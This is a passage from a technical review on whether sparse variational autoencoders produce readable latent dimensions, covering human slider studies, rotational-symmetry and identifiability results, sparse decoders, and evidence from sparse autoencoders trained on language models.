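The MNIST experiment excluded participants who reached none of the seven targets. This kept 88% of participants for the easiest 10-dimension model but only 42% for the hardest, so the results probably make the hard models look better than they are. Eight of the ten students also said that the measure of success, the percentage of agreement shown on the screen, did not match how similar the images looked. *LatentGandr* (2026), which repeats the task with a different image generator, also describes results that looked closer to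 the target despite a greater measured distance.

### No human test of a sparse VAE

Ross and colleagues tested no sparse models, and nobody seems to have published an experiment in which people other than the researchers tried to read or use the dimensions of a sparse VAE for images or sentences. VAE-based topic models, which describe documents by lists of words, may be an exception. In the sparse VAE literature, the researchers name the dimensions themselves. Mathieu and colleagues, for example, named two Fashion-MNIST dimensions "shirt shape" and "style of sleeves".

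Indirect evidence moderately favours sparsity. In *GANSlider*, Dang, Mecke and Buschek (2022) asked 138 people to reconstruct faces with between 1 and 10 sliders. More sliders made the task harder and required more actions, so having fewer dimensions helps, at least up to 10. Adding preview pictures along each slider made people's actions more goal-directed but not faster or more accurate. Ross and colleagues suspect that 100 dimensions may be impossible to understand unless only a few matter at a time, which is what adaptive sparsity is supposed to provide.

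Experiments on word vectors, which represent each word by a list of numbers, come closest to testing sparsity itself. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015) describes a test in which three judges saw five words, four of them with high values in the same dimension, and had to pick the fifth. In one example, the word to pick was "identity", and the others were "naval", "industrial", "technological" and "marine". The judges were more accurate with sparse vectors than with dense ones, and their agreement rose from 57% to 71%. The sparse vectors did not come from a VAE and there were only three judges, but the test directly compares sparse and dense codes using people.

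A similar test of a sparse VAE would need changes to the slider task. If the starting image and the target each have 6 active dimensions and share 3, a participant needs 9 of the 60 sliders. Showing only those 9 reveals part of the answer, while showing all 60 removes the advantage of sparsity. One solution is to give participants the same help with the dense model, by showing only the 9 dimensions that differ most between the two images.

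*SPINE* (2017), which used a sparse autoencoder for words, randomly selected 300 of its 1,000 dimensions for an intruder test, so the researchers could not choose the ones that looked best. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) had 432 people judge whether dimensions of vision models reflected meaning, visual properties, both or neither, and rate how hard each was to label. Combining random selection with a "neither" option would show what share of a sparse VAE's active dimensions people can read.

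## Whether sparsity singles out one set of axes

The result of a latent traversal depends on the orientation of the axes. If one dimension represents thickness and another represents slant, rotating the axes by 45 degrees can produce two dimensions that each mix both properties but together hold the same information. Training reliably produces readable axes only if something in the model or the data makes one orientation better than the others.

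### The Gaussian prior looks the same from every direction

In two dimensions, points drawn from the standard Gaussian prior form a round cloud. The density depends only on the distance from the centre, so a code of (1, 0) is as probable as (0.71, 0.71). If the encoder rotates every code and the decoder rotates it back before generating the image, the reconstructions and the fit to the prior stay the same.

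Mathieu and colleagues proved that the β-VAE objective has the same symmetry for every value of β, provided the encoder can output a Gaussian of any shape. Raising β therefore does not directly favour thickness and slant over any rotated mixture of them.

Learning the prior from the data does not necessarily remove the rotational symmetry. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) considers models of binary data in which the prior can take almost any form. As the number of observed variables grows, the data determine the decoder more precisely, but only up to a rotation of the latent space.

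### An impossibility theorem and 12,000 models

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a more general result in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. For any prior that has a density and two or more independent dimensions, infinitely many reversible functions mix every dimension into every other one and leave the prior unchanged. With a Gaussian prior, a 45-degree rotation is enough. With other priors, one can convert each coordinate to a Gaussian, rotate, and convert back.

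A decoder that first undoes the mixing generates exactly the same data from the mixed codes as the original decoder does from the unmixed codes. The data alone therefore cannot determine which of the two codes contains the true factors. Disentanglement is still possible, but it requires inductive biases built into the model that suit the data.

The researchers also compared six VAE-based methods by training more than 12,000 models, using six strengths per method, 50 random seeds and seven data sets with known factors. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. Because of the seed, a model with a poor setting often scored higher than one with a good setting.

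Without labels, nobody could reliably tell which runs had high disentanglement scores, because neither the ELBO nor the reconstruction error tracked those scores consistently. Locatello and colleagues also chose the best setting for one seed and tested it on another. On the same data set and metric, the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model 80.7% of the time. When they changed both, this fell to 54.9%.

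None of the six methods was designed to produce sparse codes, so the comparison does not show whether sparsity would reduce the influence of the seed. The theorem does not cover a spike-and-slab prior, which has no density because it gives exact zeros positive probability.

### The encoder's noise favours some axes

Ordinary VAEs often find better axes than a random rotation would give. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* traces this to a simplification in the standard encoder, which outputs one noise variance per dimension and no correlations between dimensions. The plausible codes for an image therefore form an ellipse whose axes are parallel to the latent axes. Most rotations would tilt this ellipse into a shape the encoder cannot output.

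The paper illustrates this with a linear decoder that turns two latent values, x and y, into three outputs: 4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y. Noise in the code adds an average squared error of

50σₓ² + 3σᵧ².

The KL penalty depends mainly on the product of the two variances. If this product is fixed at 1, the smallest possible error is 24.5, which the encoder reaches by making x much more precise than y. After a 45-degree rotation, the coefficients become 30.5 and 22.5, and the smallest error rises to 52.4 because the two axes now affect the output about equally and the encoder gains little by making one less precise than the other. When the noise variances are small, the rotation lowers the ELBO by ½ ln(52.4²/24.5²), or about 0.8 nats per input.

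The best axes are those whose effects on the output are at right angles to each other. Principal component analysis works in a similar way. It finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the next such direction at right angles to the first. A nonlinear VAE does something like this separately around each code.

The researchers tested the explanation by training a β-VAE whose encoder could output correlated noise, which restores the symmetry. The table gives average disentanglement scores on a scale from 0 to 1, based on a variant of MIG. Each artificial data set embeds a flat square in a space with more dimensions.

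| Data | β-VAE | VAE | Autoencoder | β-VAE with correlated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Square, linear embedding | 0.99 | – | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Square, nonlinear embedding | 0.73 | – | 0.59 | 0.42 |

Allowing correlated noise removed the β-VAE's advantage over an ordinary autoencoder. The scores on dSprites varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.15 for the β-VAE. Mathieu and colleagues, who used a different metric, found no gain on dSprites from raising β with the standard prior. They did get better scores when they made the prior depend on direction, either by giving it a different variance in each dimension or by replacing the Gaussian with a heavier-tailed distribution.

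PCA-like axes are not always meaningful. They separate thickness from slant if the two properties change the pixels in different ways and by different amounts, which is not guaranteed. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, showed that the standard benchmarks happen to suit VAEs' bias toward such axes. They altered each image slightly, preserving all the factors but changing how the images vary. The leading VAE-based methods then failed to disentangle the factors, while a non-VAE method did as well as before.

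### Two switches and a 45-degree turn

A sparse prior depends on direction in a different way, because many codes lie exactly on the axes. Suppose a code has two dimensions, and each is active with probability 0.2, independently of the other. An input with only the first dimension active might have the code (1, 0). A 45-degree rotation changes this to (0.71, 0.71), which has two active dimensions.

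| Dimensions on | Share of inputs | Active before rotation | Active after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 64% | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly one | 32% | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 4% | 2 | 2 |
| Average | | 0.40 | 0.72 |

The original axes use an average of 0.40 active dimensions per input, and the rotated ones use 0.72. With a spike-and-slab prior and α = 0.2, turning on the second dimension adds ln 4, or 1.4 nats, to the spike penalty. If that dimension's noise variance is 0.01, it also adds 1.8 nats to the slab penalty. The rotated code's penalty is therefore 3.2 nats higher on 32% of inputs, or about 1.0 nat higher per input on average. In this case, sparsity breaks the symmetry without relying on the shape of the encoder's noise.

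All of the loss comes from inputs with exactly one of the two dimensions on. When neither is on, rotation leaves both at zero, and when both are on, the count of active dimensions is 2 before and after rotation. Sparsity can therefore separate two dimensions only to the extent that each is sometimes on without the other.

### Dimensions that always switch on together

Suppose two latent dimensions encode the height and width of a hat, so that both are on when there is a hat and off when there is none. If their slabs are standard Gaussians, the active codes form the same round cloud as in an ordinary VAE. Rotating the two dimensions then changes neither the number of active dimensions nor the prior density. So a dimension for "taller and wider" and another for "taller and narrower" satisfy the sparse prior as well as height and width.

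The number of independent angles by which a group of dimensions can rotate grows quickly with the group's size, from one for two dimensions to 15 for six. This would explain why the Smiley experiment separated hats from mouths more clearly than it separated the variables within a hat.

It also applies to the digit model of Sangari Abiz and colleagues, in which the dimensions for thickness, slant and vertical squeezing were active for all ten digits. If all three are active for every image, the sparse prior cannot distinguish them from rotated mixtures of them. Differences in the active set between images help to fix the axes, but the alignment loss penalises those differences within a class, which makes the problem worse. Differences between classes remain, so a dimension used for all footwear can still be separated from one used only for boots. But if several dimensions were used only for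 boots, the prior could not distinguish them from their rotated mixtures.

This argument is based on the formulas, and the encoder's noise may counteract it. If height changes many more pixels than width, an encoder with uncorrelated noise will favour axes near height and width, even though the two always switch on together. The axes are then fixed for the same reason as in an ordinary VAE, and they have the same weakness, which is that they depend on the pixels rather than the meaning.

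The sparse prior and the encoder can also favor different axes. Suppose two dimensions are each on for 20% of inputs and both are on for 19%, so that exactly one is on for 2%. Rotating away from the meaningful axes then loses only 0.02 × 3.2, or about 0.06 nats, from the sparse prior. If the axes the encoder favors lie at 45 degrees to the meaningful ones and gain 0.8 nats whenever both dimensions are on, the rotation gains 0.19 × 0.8, or about 0.15 nats, which outweighs the loss. If the dimensions switched on independently, the rotation would lose 1.0 nat and gain only 0.03.

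A Laplace slab would remove much of this freedom, because its log-density depends on the sum of the coordinates' absolute values, which changes when the code rotates. Independent component analysis (ICA), an older method for separating mixed signals, relies on the same fact and assumes that its sources are not Gaussian. The thresholded Laplace codes of Fallah and Rozell may therefore have better-defined axes within a group than codes with Gaussian slabs. Training each model with several seeds and comparing the dimensions that switch on together could test this.

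### Which changes are harmless

Some freedom always remains in the choice of axes, but most of it does not affect readability. *Object-centric architectures enable efficient causal representation learning* (2023) calls latent variables disentangled if a method recovers the true ones except for their order and a separate transformation of each. In the simplest case, the transformation changes the unit and the zero point, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

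Reordering the dimensions puts heel height in dimension 10 of one model and dimension 28 of another. Rescaling or flipping an axis changes the numbers but not the pictures in a traversal. A nonlinear distortion may make equal steps along the dimension produce small changes in heel height at one end and large ones at the other. The name "heel height" still fits as long as the distortion is reversible and involves only that dimension. A rotation is harmful because it mixes two variables in one dimension.

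For linear decoders, sparse codes can leave only harmless changes. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) assumes that no two sparse codes produce the same output, and that each of N codes has at most k nonzero values out of m. If the codes come from a suitable random procedure, then

N = (k + 1)/β × C(m, k)

examples determine the decoder and the codes, up to order and scale, with a probability of at least 1 − β. Here β is the accepted chance of failure, and C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k dimensions out of m. With 2 of 10 dimensions active and β = 0.01, the formula gives 13,500 examples. With 6 of 60, it gives 35 billion. These numbers are sufficient but may not be necessary.

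*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends uniqueness guarantees to noisy data. Its guarantees also require sufficiently diverse codes. If two dimensions are always on together, any other pair of columns that spans the same plane can replace their decoder columns, and the codes stay equally sparse.

A result for nonlinear decoders leads to the same conclusion. *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (2022) considers latent variables that follow a mixture of Gaussians and a decoder that is piecewise affine, or made of linear pieces, as in ReLU networks. The decoder must also satisfy a weak condition that limits the extent to which it can map different codes to the same output. The data then determine the latent variables up to an affine map, which can rotate, stretch, shear and shift them.

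The narrow-peak prior of Mathieu and colleagues is such a mixture. In two dimensions it consists of a small round Gaussian (both dimensions off), a large round one (both on) and two elongated ones that lie along the axes (one on, one off). An affine map that leaves this mixture unchanged must keep the round components round and the elongated ones on the axes, so it can only swap or flip the axes. But if the dimensions always switch on together, the elongated components are missing and every rotation again leaves the mixture unchanged.

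The restriction on the decoder matters because a more flexible decoder could undo a swirl that leaves codes near the axes in place and mixes the two values only when both dimensions are well away from zero. Each dimension would then represent one value when active alone but a mixture when the other was also active. A ReLU network with many small pieces could approximate such a swirl closely. Mathieu and colleagues give a reason to think such swirls are unlikely in practice. The encoder's noise makes nearby codes stand for similar inputs, so the ELBO is higher for smooth, simple arrangements than for contorted ones that generate the same data. They make this point in reply to Locatello and colleagues, and name the rotation of a standard Gaussian prior as the important exception.

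Real models may also violate the theorem's conditions. *Latent Class Mixed Model Variational Autoencoders for Scalable Phenotyping of Health Trajectories* (2026) examines them for its own VAE. The decoder uses a smooth activation, so it is not piecewise affine. Training estimates the noise variance, which the theorem assumes is known, and nothing ensures that different codes give different outputs.

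### Sparse connections from latent dimensions to outputs

The strongest positive results for VAEs concern sparse decoders, in which each output depends on only a few latent dimensions. If an output depends on one dimension, rotating the axes would make it depend on two. The connections between dimensions and outputs can therefore single out one set of axes, even when the pattern of which dimensions are on or off cannot.

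*Interpretable VAEs for nonlinear group factor analysis* (Ainsworth, Foti and colleagues, 2018) introduced an early model of this kind, oi-VAE (for "output interpretable"). It divides the outputs into known groups, such as the joints of a body, and gives each group its own decoder. A penalty removes whole connections between a latent dimension and a group. Training could reduce the penalty by merely shrinking these connections and enlarging the weights in later layers, so a prior on the later weights discourages this.

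The researchers first tested the model on 8-by-8-pixel images with one bright row each, and each of the model's 8 latent dimensions came to control one row. They then used recordings of a walking person, with 59 joint angles from 29 joints. In the model with 16 latent dimensions, dimension 1 mainly affected the left foot and leg, and dimension 9 mainly affected the right arm and wrist.

The connections did not distinguish all the dimensions. Dimensions 2 and 10 had the same three strongest joints (the head, upper neck and lower neck), and dimensions 6, 11 and 14 all mainly affected the back and thorax. A list of joints shows where such a dimension acts, but not which movement it encodes or whether it is a mixture of the others in its group. Ainsworth and colleagues also wrote that sparsity in the latent values "does not actually provide any interpretability in the data generating process".

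Moran and colleagues developed the idea into a model with a proof of identifiability. Their sparse VAE has a vector of weights wⱼ for each output j, or feature, and multiplies the code by these weights before decoding that feature:

xⱼ = fⱼ(wⱼ ⊙ z) + noise,

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. If an entry of wⱼ is zero, the corresponding latent dimension cannot affect the feature. A spike-and-slab prior of a continuous kind pushes most entries towards zero. In variational sparse coding such a prior applies to the codes, but here it applies to the decoder's weights, which are the same for every input.

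The proof relies on anchor features, each of which depends on only one factor. In a collection of articles, an anchor could be a word that appears only in connection with one topic. Every factor must have at least two anchors that depend on it through the same function. The proof doesn't require knowing in advance which features are anchors.

The first part of the proof assumes that the anchors are known. Each anchor is a noisy measurement of a single factor. Any other solution that fits the data equally well must also generate that anchor from a single latent dimension. This dimension must be an invertible function of the true factor, because mixing in a second factor would change the anchor.

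The second part shows how to find the anchors from the covariances between features. Suppose two factors each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.6. Two features that both equal the first factor plus noise have a covariance of 1. Either one has a covariance of 0.6 with an anchor for the second factor, and 0.68 with a feature equal to 0.5 times the first factor plus 0.3 times the second. Anchors for the same factor therefore have a higher covariance with each other than with other features. This requires that features which mix factors do not respond too strongly, and that each factor's variance is larger than its covariance with any other factor. If every article about sport also discussed politics, the two topics would be impossible to separate.

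The theorem allows the factors to be correlated, which most earlier proofs of this kind did not allow without extra information, but it requires infinite data. In the journal version, Moran and colleagues add that a trained sparse VAE recovers the true factors if training reaches the maximum of the ELBO and the encoder can represent the exact distribution of codes. They do not prove that training reaches this maximum.

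### What the sparse decoder recovered

In a small test, Moran and colleagues generated 1,000 examples from two factors with a correlation of 0.6. Each example had seven features:

z₁, 2z₁, 3z₁², 4z₂, 5z₂, 6 sin z₂ and 7z₁z₂, all with added noise.

The sparse VAE had five latent dimensions. It switched off three and recovered both factors, whereas an ordinary VAE recovered the second fairly well but not the first. No two of these features depend on a factor through exactly the same function, so the method worked even though the data didn't strictly meet the anchor condition.

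In repeated tests, the sparse VAE had higher DCI disentanglement scores than the ordinary VAE at every level of correlation between the factors. Its scores stayed steady up to a correlation of 0.4 and then declined. Variational sparse coding did worse than both. Moran and colleagues suggest that this is because its prior is designed for data in which some factors are absent from each example, while here the true factors are present in every example and only their connections to the features are sparse.

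The researchers also used three real data sets: ratings of 300 films, word counts from about 10,000 abstracts of scientific papers, and gene activity in 3,005 mouse brain cells. For the films and abstracts, the table gives the negative log-likelihood of new data, where lower is better. For the cells, it gives the accuracy of a classifier that predicts cell type from the code.

| Model | Films | Abstracts | Cell type |
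|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse VAE | 170.9 | 245.0 | 95% |
| Ordinary VAE | 175.9 | 252.6 | 94% |
| Variational sparse coding | 192.2 | 252.9 | 89% |
| oi-VAE | 212.1 | 260.6 | 80% |

These results show that sparse connections do not have to make a model less accurate. They cannot confirm that the model found the true factors, because those are unknown for real data. The method is slow because each training step runs the decoder once for every feature, which is 500 times for the abstracts.

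### Newer proofs

Recent work has relaxed the conditions on sparse connections. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* proves a form of identifiability that does not require the true process to be sparse. The learned decoder must only have no more dependencies between latent dimensions and outputs than the true one, so sparsity serves as a preference for the simplest explanation. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) requires each latent variable to have a distinct effect on some subset of the observed variables. The latent variables must also be independent or depend on a known label, such as the source of the data.

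*DSReg* (2026) uses no decoder. It starts with methods that recover the latent variables up to a linear mixture, then separates the variables using differences in their patterns of connections. Under its assumptions, only the variables' order and signs are left undetermined. The paper also notes that in linear models with Gaussian variables, sparse connections can make it possible to separate the variables, as non-Gaussian sources do in ICA.

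*Mechanistic Independence* (2025) proves a weaker kind of result, which separates groups of latent dimensions from each other without requiring each factor to occupy a single dimension. This may suit attributes with several variables better. For example, one group could contain everything about a hat, with height and width still mixed inside it. The paper's results also help to explain an earlier observation that penalising the absolute values of the decoder's derivatives breaks the rotational symmetry of a VAE. These derivatives measure how much each output changes with each latent dimension. They can differ from image to image, so the penalty does not require a pixel to have a fixed meaning.

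Proofs that sparse latent values single out one set of axes rely on more than sparsity. *Complete or Sparse* assumes that the latent variables behind the data are sparse, and proves that the best encoders recover them up to a linear transformation, which can still mix them, if there are enough neurons. The encoder's neurons correspond to single variables when the theory also requires their values to be non-negative and limits their total energy. Non-negativity rules out many rotations. For example, rotating (1, 0) and (0, 1) by 45 degrees gives one code with a negative value. Variational sparse coding lacks this constraint because its Gaussian slabs allow negative values.

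*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) observes that two SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features. It proves that the sparse codes are nearly unique if the decoder approximately preserves the lengths of sparse codes. This condition concerns the learned decoder, so in principle one can examine it after training.

### From a recovered variable to a name

A theorem of this kind guarantees that a latent dimension matches a variable in the assumed process behind the data, but people may have no word for that variable. One of the factors that Moran and colleagues found in the abstracts has "given", "network", "method", "bayesian" and "neural" as its strongest words. They say it is about neural networks, but "given" and "method" would fit almost any topic.

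People may also have words for more than one set of axes. For example, one can describe a rectangle by its height and width or by its area and proportions. A model that recovers area and proportions has found readable dimensions, but a benchmark that records height and width would give it a low disentanglement score.

Even when a factor shows a clear pattern, more than one name can fit it. The four films most strongly tied to one factor in the film ratings were three from the *Star Wars* series and the first *Indiana Jones*. Moran and colleagues call them science fiction blockbusters from the 1980s. But *Indiana Jones* is an adventure film, and the first *Star Wars* came out in 1977. "Films that George Lucas helped to create" fits all four, and so does "films with Harrison Ford". To choose between these names, one would have to look at how the factor affects the ratings of other films.

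## What sparse autoencoders for language models add to the evidence

Nobody has tested the readability of sparse VAEs on a large scale, but many researchers have tried to read sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on language models. Both kinds of model rest on the assumption that a latent dimension is more likely to have a nameable meaning if only a few dimensions are active at a time.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) encodes this list as a much longer one in which nearly all values are zero. Its decoder is usually linear, so each latent dimension adds a fixed direction to the reconstruction, multiplied by the dimension's value. Papers on SAEs call each latent dimension a feature. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest values for each token.

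A VAE for images encodes the data directly, for example 784 pixels in 60 latent dimensions. An SAE encodes another network's activations and usually has far more latent dimensions than inputs. One study used 73,728 features to encode 2,304 activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. An SAE also has no random code and no prior, and its latent values are normally zero or positive. Its linear decoder and non-negative values both help to fix the axes, which should make SAEs easier to read than VAEs. Their larger number of features should make them harder to read, because more features allow more ways to describe the same activations.

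### Do two training runs find the same features?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Both SAEs saw the same text in the same order and differed only in their random initial weights. Since the numbering of features is arbitrary, the researchers paired the features of the two SAEs so as to maximise their average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. (Cosine similarity is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

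Only 42% of the features were shared. For an SAE with 131,000 features trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each one appeared in none of the others.

Unshared features were harder to explain on average, but some had clear meanings. A language model described one as abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and this description predicted well where the feature was active. The feature paired with it in the other SAE responded to fragments of longer words. A feature can therefore be readable even if another training run would not produce it.

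Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. More training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at around 8%. The two studies used different models, numbers of features and matching rules, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

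Removing the stable features harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable features, which are active less often. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned word fragments more often than descriptions of stable ones (39% compared with 11%).

Gerasimov and colleagues trace part of the instability to the rotation problem that also affects VAEs. They generated artificial data from 100 directions in a 32-dimensional space, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run. Features from the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, although the planes found in different runs matched better than chance. In GPT-2, the unstable features of different runs also spanned similar subspaces. These results do not prove that every unstable feature has the same cause.

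The type and strength of the sparsity mattered too, as these results for SAEs with 16,384 features show.

| SAE trained on GPT-2 | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on absolute values | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

Among the TopK SAEs, having fewer active features made the features more reproducible but worsened reconstruction. The penalty on absolute values gave the most stable features, which fits the earlier argument that such a penalty, like a Laplace slab, limits rotation of the axes.

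By the same argument, sparse VAEs with Gaussian slabs should have unstable dimensions wherever several are active together. Papers on these models do not seem to report how many active dimensions reappear when the model is retrained with a new seed.

### Features that split or develop gaps

A larger SAE can split one feature into several narrower ones. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into separate features for question marks, full stops and commas. Each of these is readable, but no feature represents punctuation as a whole any more. The paper also cites a finding that when an SAE doubles in size, only a third of the larger SAE's features represent new concepts, and the rest are sparser versions of concepts the smaller one already had.

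Absorption is harder to notice because the general feature remains but fails to activate on some inputs it should cover. In an example from *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), a feature for words starting with S is inactive for "short" because a more specific feature indicates the initial S instead.

A small calculation shows why this can lower the loss. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have directions at right angles, and the reconstruction needs a value of 1 along each. With both features active, the absolute values add up to 2. If the "short" feature instead points halfway between the two directions, it gives the same reconstruction alone with a value of 1.41, so both the penalty and the number of active features fall. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, analyses a similar two-feature case but cautions that this case does not prove that the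 best possible SAE absorbs features.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured feature splitting and absorption in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. It used simple classifiers to recognise a word's first letter from one or more SAE features. Allowing a second feature raised accuracy sharply for L but hardly at all for N, which suggests that the feature for L had split. Absorption was more common in SAEs with more features and in those with fewer active at a time. The review puts the highest average absorption rates at about 0.35.

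Feature splitting can eventually stop. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested SAEs on small networks trained for a task with a known limit on the number of meaningful features. As the SAEs grew, the number of features levelled off with a moderate sparsity penalty but kept rising with a very weak one.

Absorption should also be possible in sparse VAEs. Suppose one dimension produces the shaft of a boot and another adds a heel, which only some boots have. If one number can describe both the shaft and the heel well enough, a single dimension that produces both for heeled boots would avoid the penalty for activating a second one (4.6 nats in variational sparse coding with α = 0.01). The "shaft" dimension would then be inactive for heeled boots that clearly have a shaft, so it would fail the test that a dimension be active whenever its attribute is present.

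The Smiley experiment could not reveal absorption, because its attributes appeared independently. Absorption requires an attribute that occurs only together with a more general one. Nobody seems to have measured it in a sparse VAE.

### Readable features from random networks

Some readable features appear even in networks that have learned nothing, although such features are often taken as evidence of what a network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions with random weights. For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote a description based on text that activated the feature, then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in other passages activated the feature.

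In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained networks, especially in the larger models. Replacing each token's input with fresh random noise lowered the scores nearly to chance, so the test does not give high scores to all features.

Features from random networks mostly responded to one token or a few, such as "trainers" or "papers", while features from the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety of tokens. A random network still passes on information about which word it received, so the features an SAE finds there may describe the text correctly without revealing any learned computation. Gerasimov and colleagues found that a second seed helps to expose such cases. Features from a randomly initialised GPT-2 seldom reappeared with the second seed, even though their descriptions could score highly.

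In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and froze either the SAE's encoder or its decoder at its random initial directions. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder could learn, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

These baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs. Descriptions of their features predicted the features' activity with an accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAEs and 0.5 for guessing. When a single feature had to detect a concept, the baselines scored 0.69 and the trained SAEs 0.72. On a test of changing one fact about a subject without altering others, the baselines scored 0.73 and the trained SAEs 0.72.

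However, the soft-frozen version is not completely random, because a direction that starts at right angles to a meaningful one can still turn far enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. With a fully frozen decoder, the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6, and in one type of SAE the variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The results therefore show that common tests are too easy to pass, but they don't show that training an SAE achieves nothing.

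Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, which limits the active features across a whole batch instead of for each input, recovered 3 of the 3,200 yet still explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43%, and the other three designs recovered 7–9%. All the SAEs had the same target number of active features, so that number alone did not determine how many of the known features they recovered.

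Researchers could adapt the control of randomising the language model to image VAEs by freezing the encoder or decoder at random values and asking people to name the resulting dimensions. The traversal studies of sparse VAEs do not appear to include such a control, so it is hard to say how many of their nameable dimensions depend on what the model learned.

### Does changing a feature do what its label predicts?

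Steering is the closest equivalent of a latent traversal. It means adding a feature's direction to the activations while the language model is writing, to see how the text changes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this for 500 concepts with Gemma Scope SAEs on two Gemma 2 models. Another language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

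They also tested how well each method detected concepts in text. The table compares SAEs with prompting and with two methods that learn a direction from labelled examples. One subtracts the average activations of texts without the concept from those of texts with it. The other, ReFT-r1, trains a direction for detection and steering together.

| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (0.5 = chance) |
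|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

Choosing SAE features with labelled examples made them much better at detecting concepts but no better at steering, so we can know when a feature is active without knowing what it does. ReFT-r1 also uses a single direction for each concept, so that restriction alone does not explain why SAEs scored low. Wu and colleagues attribute the low score partly to poor labels, which were written by an automated system and often described single tokens instead of broader ideas.

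*Steering LLMs?* (2026) supports this explanation. It used labelled data sets to help label the features and found that SAEs steered much better than *AxBench* had reported, though still not as well as prompting.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, first released in 2025, that SAEs are more useful for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. Someone who wants a text about the Golden Gate Bridge can ask for it, whereas someone who doesn't know which properties of a headline attract readers gains more from a list of candidate concepts. In one study they describe, researchers trained an SAE on representations of texts, selected the features that predicted a target such as reader engagement, and had a language model name them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and raters found them more helpful.

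Another study looked at how a language model writes rhymes. After the model wrote a line ending in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the line that would end with that word. Experiments that altered the model's activations confirmed that it had planned the rhyme. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that SAEs have also produced interpretable features for images.

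Researchers can use unreliable features for discovery because they can check the proposed concepts separately. If a feature leads them to suspect that headlines about protests attract readers, they can label the headlines themselves and test the claim without using the feature again. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider steering and other uses of known concepts more important than discovery, and that SAEs may improve at these too.

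For VAEs, a label from a traversal should match the dimension's effect more closely than an SAE label does, because the decoder's output shows the effect directly, whereas a steered language model processes the change through many more layers. A label based only on which inputs activate a dimension, as in a heat map of class averages, may fail to match the effect, as an SAE label may. VAEs can also help with discovery, as the zoom dimension did for the lemon photographs.

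### Adding a VAE's noise to a sparse autoencoder

*Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (Baker and Li, 2025) directly tests whether VAE-style noise makes SAE features more interpretable. Baker and Li expected the noise to push features apart and organise them more clearly. Their model adds random noise with a variance of 1 to every latent value, then keeps the k largest. Its loss includes the KL divergence from a standard Gaussian prior. They compared it with an ordinary TopK SAE, training both on first-layer activations from Pythia-70M as it processed short, simple stories.

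The noisy version preserved the language model's predictions less well and had many more features that were never active. When Baker and Li inspected individual features, they found no large difference in interpretability. The noisy version did better on two benchmarks that test whether removing selected features affects one concept and spares others. Baker and Li concluded that simply adding variational methods does not make features more interpretable or better organised.

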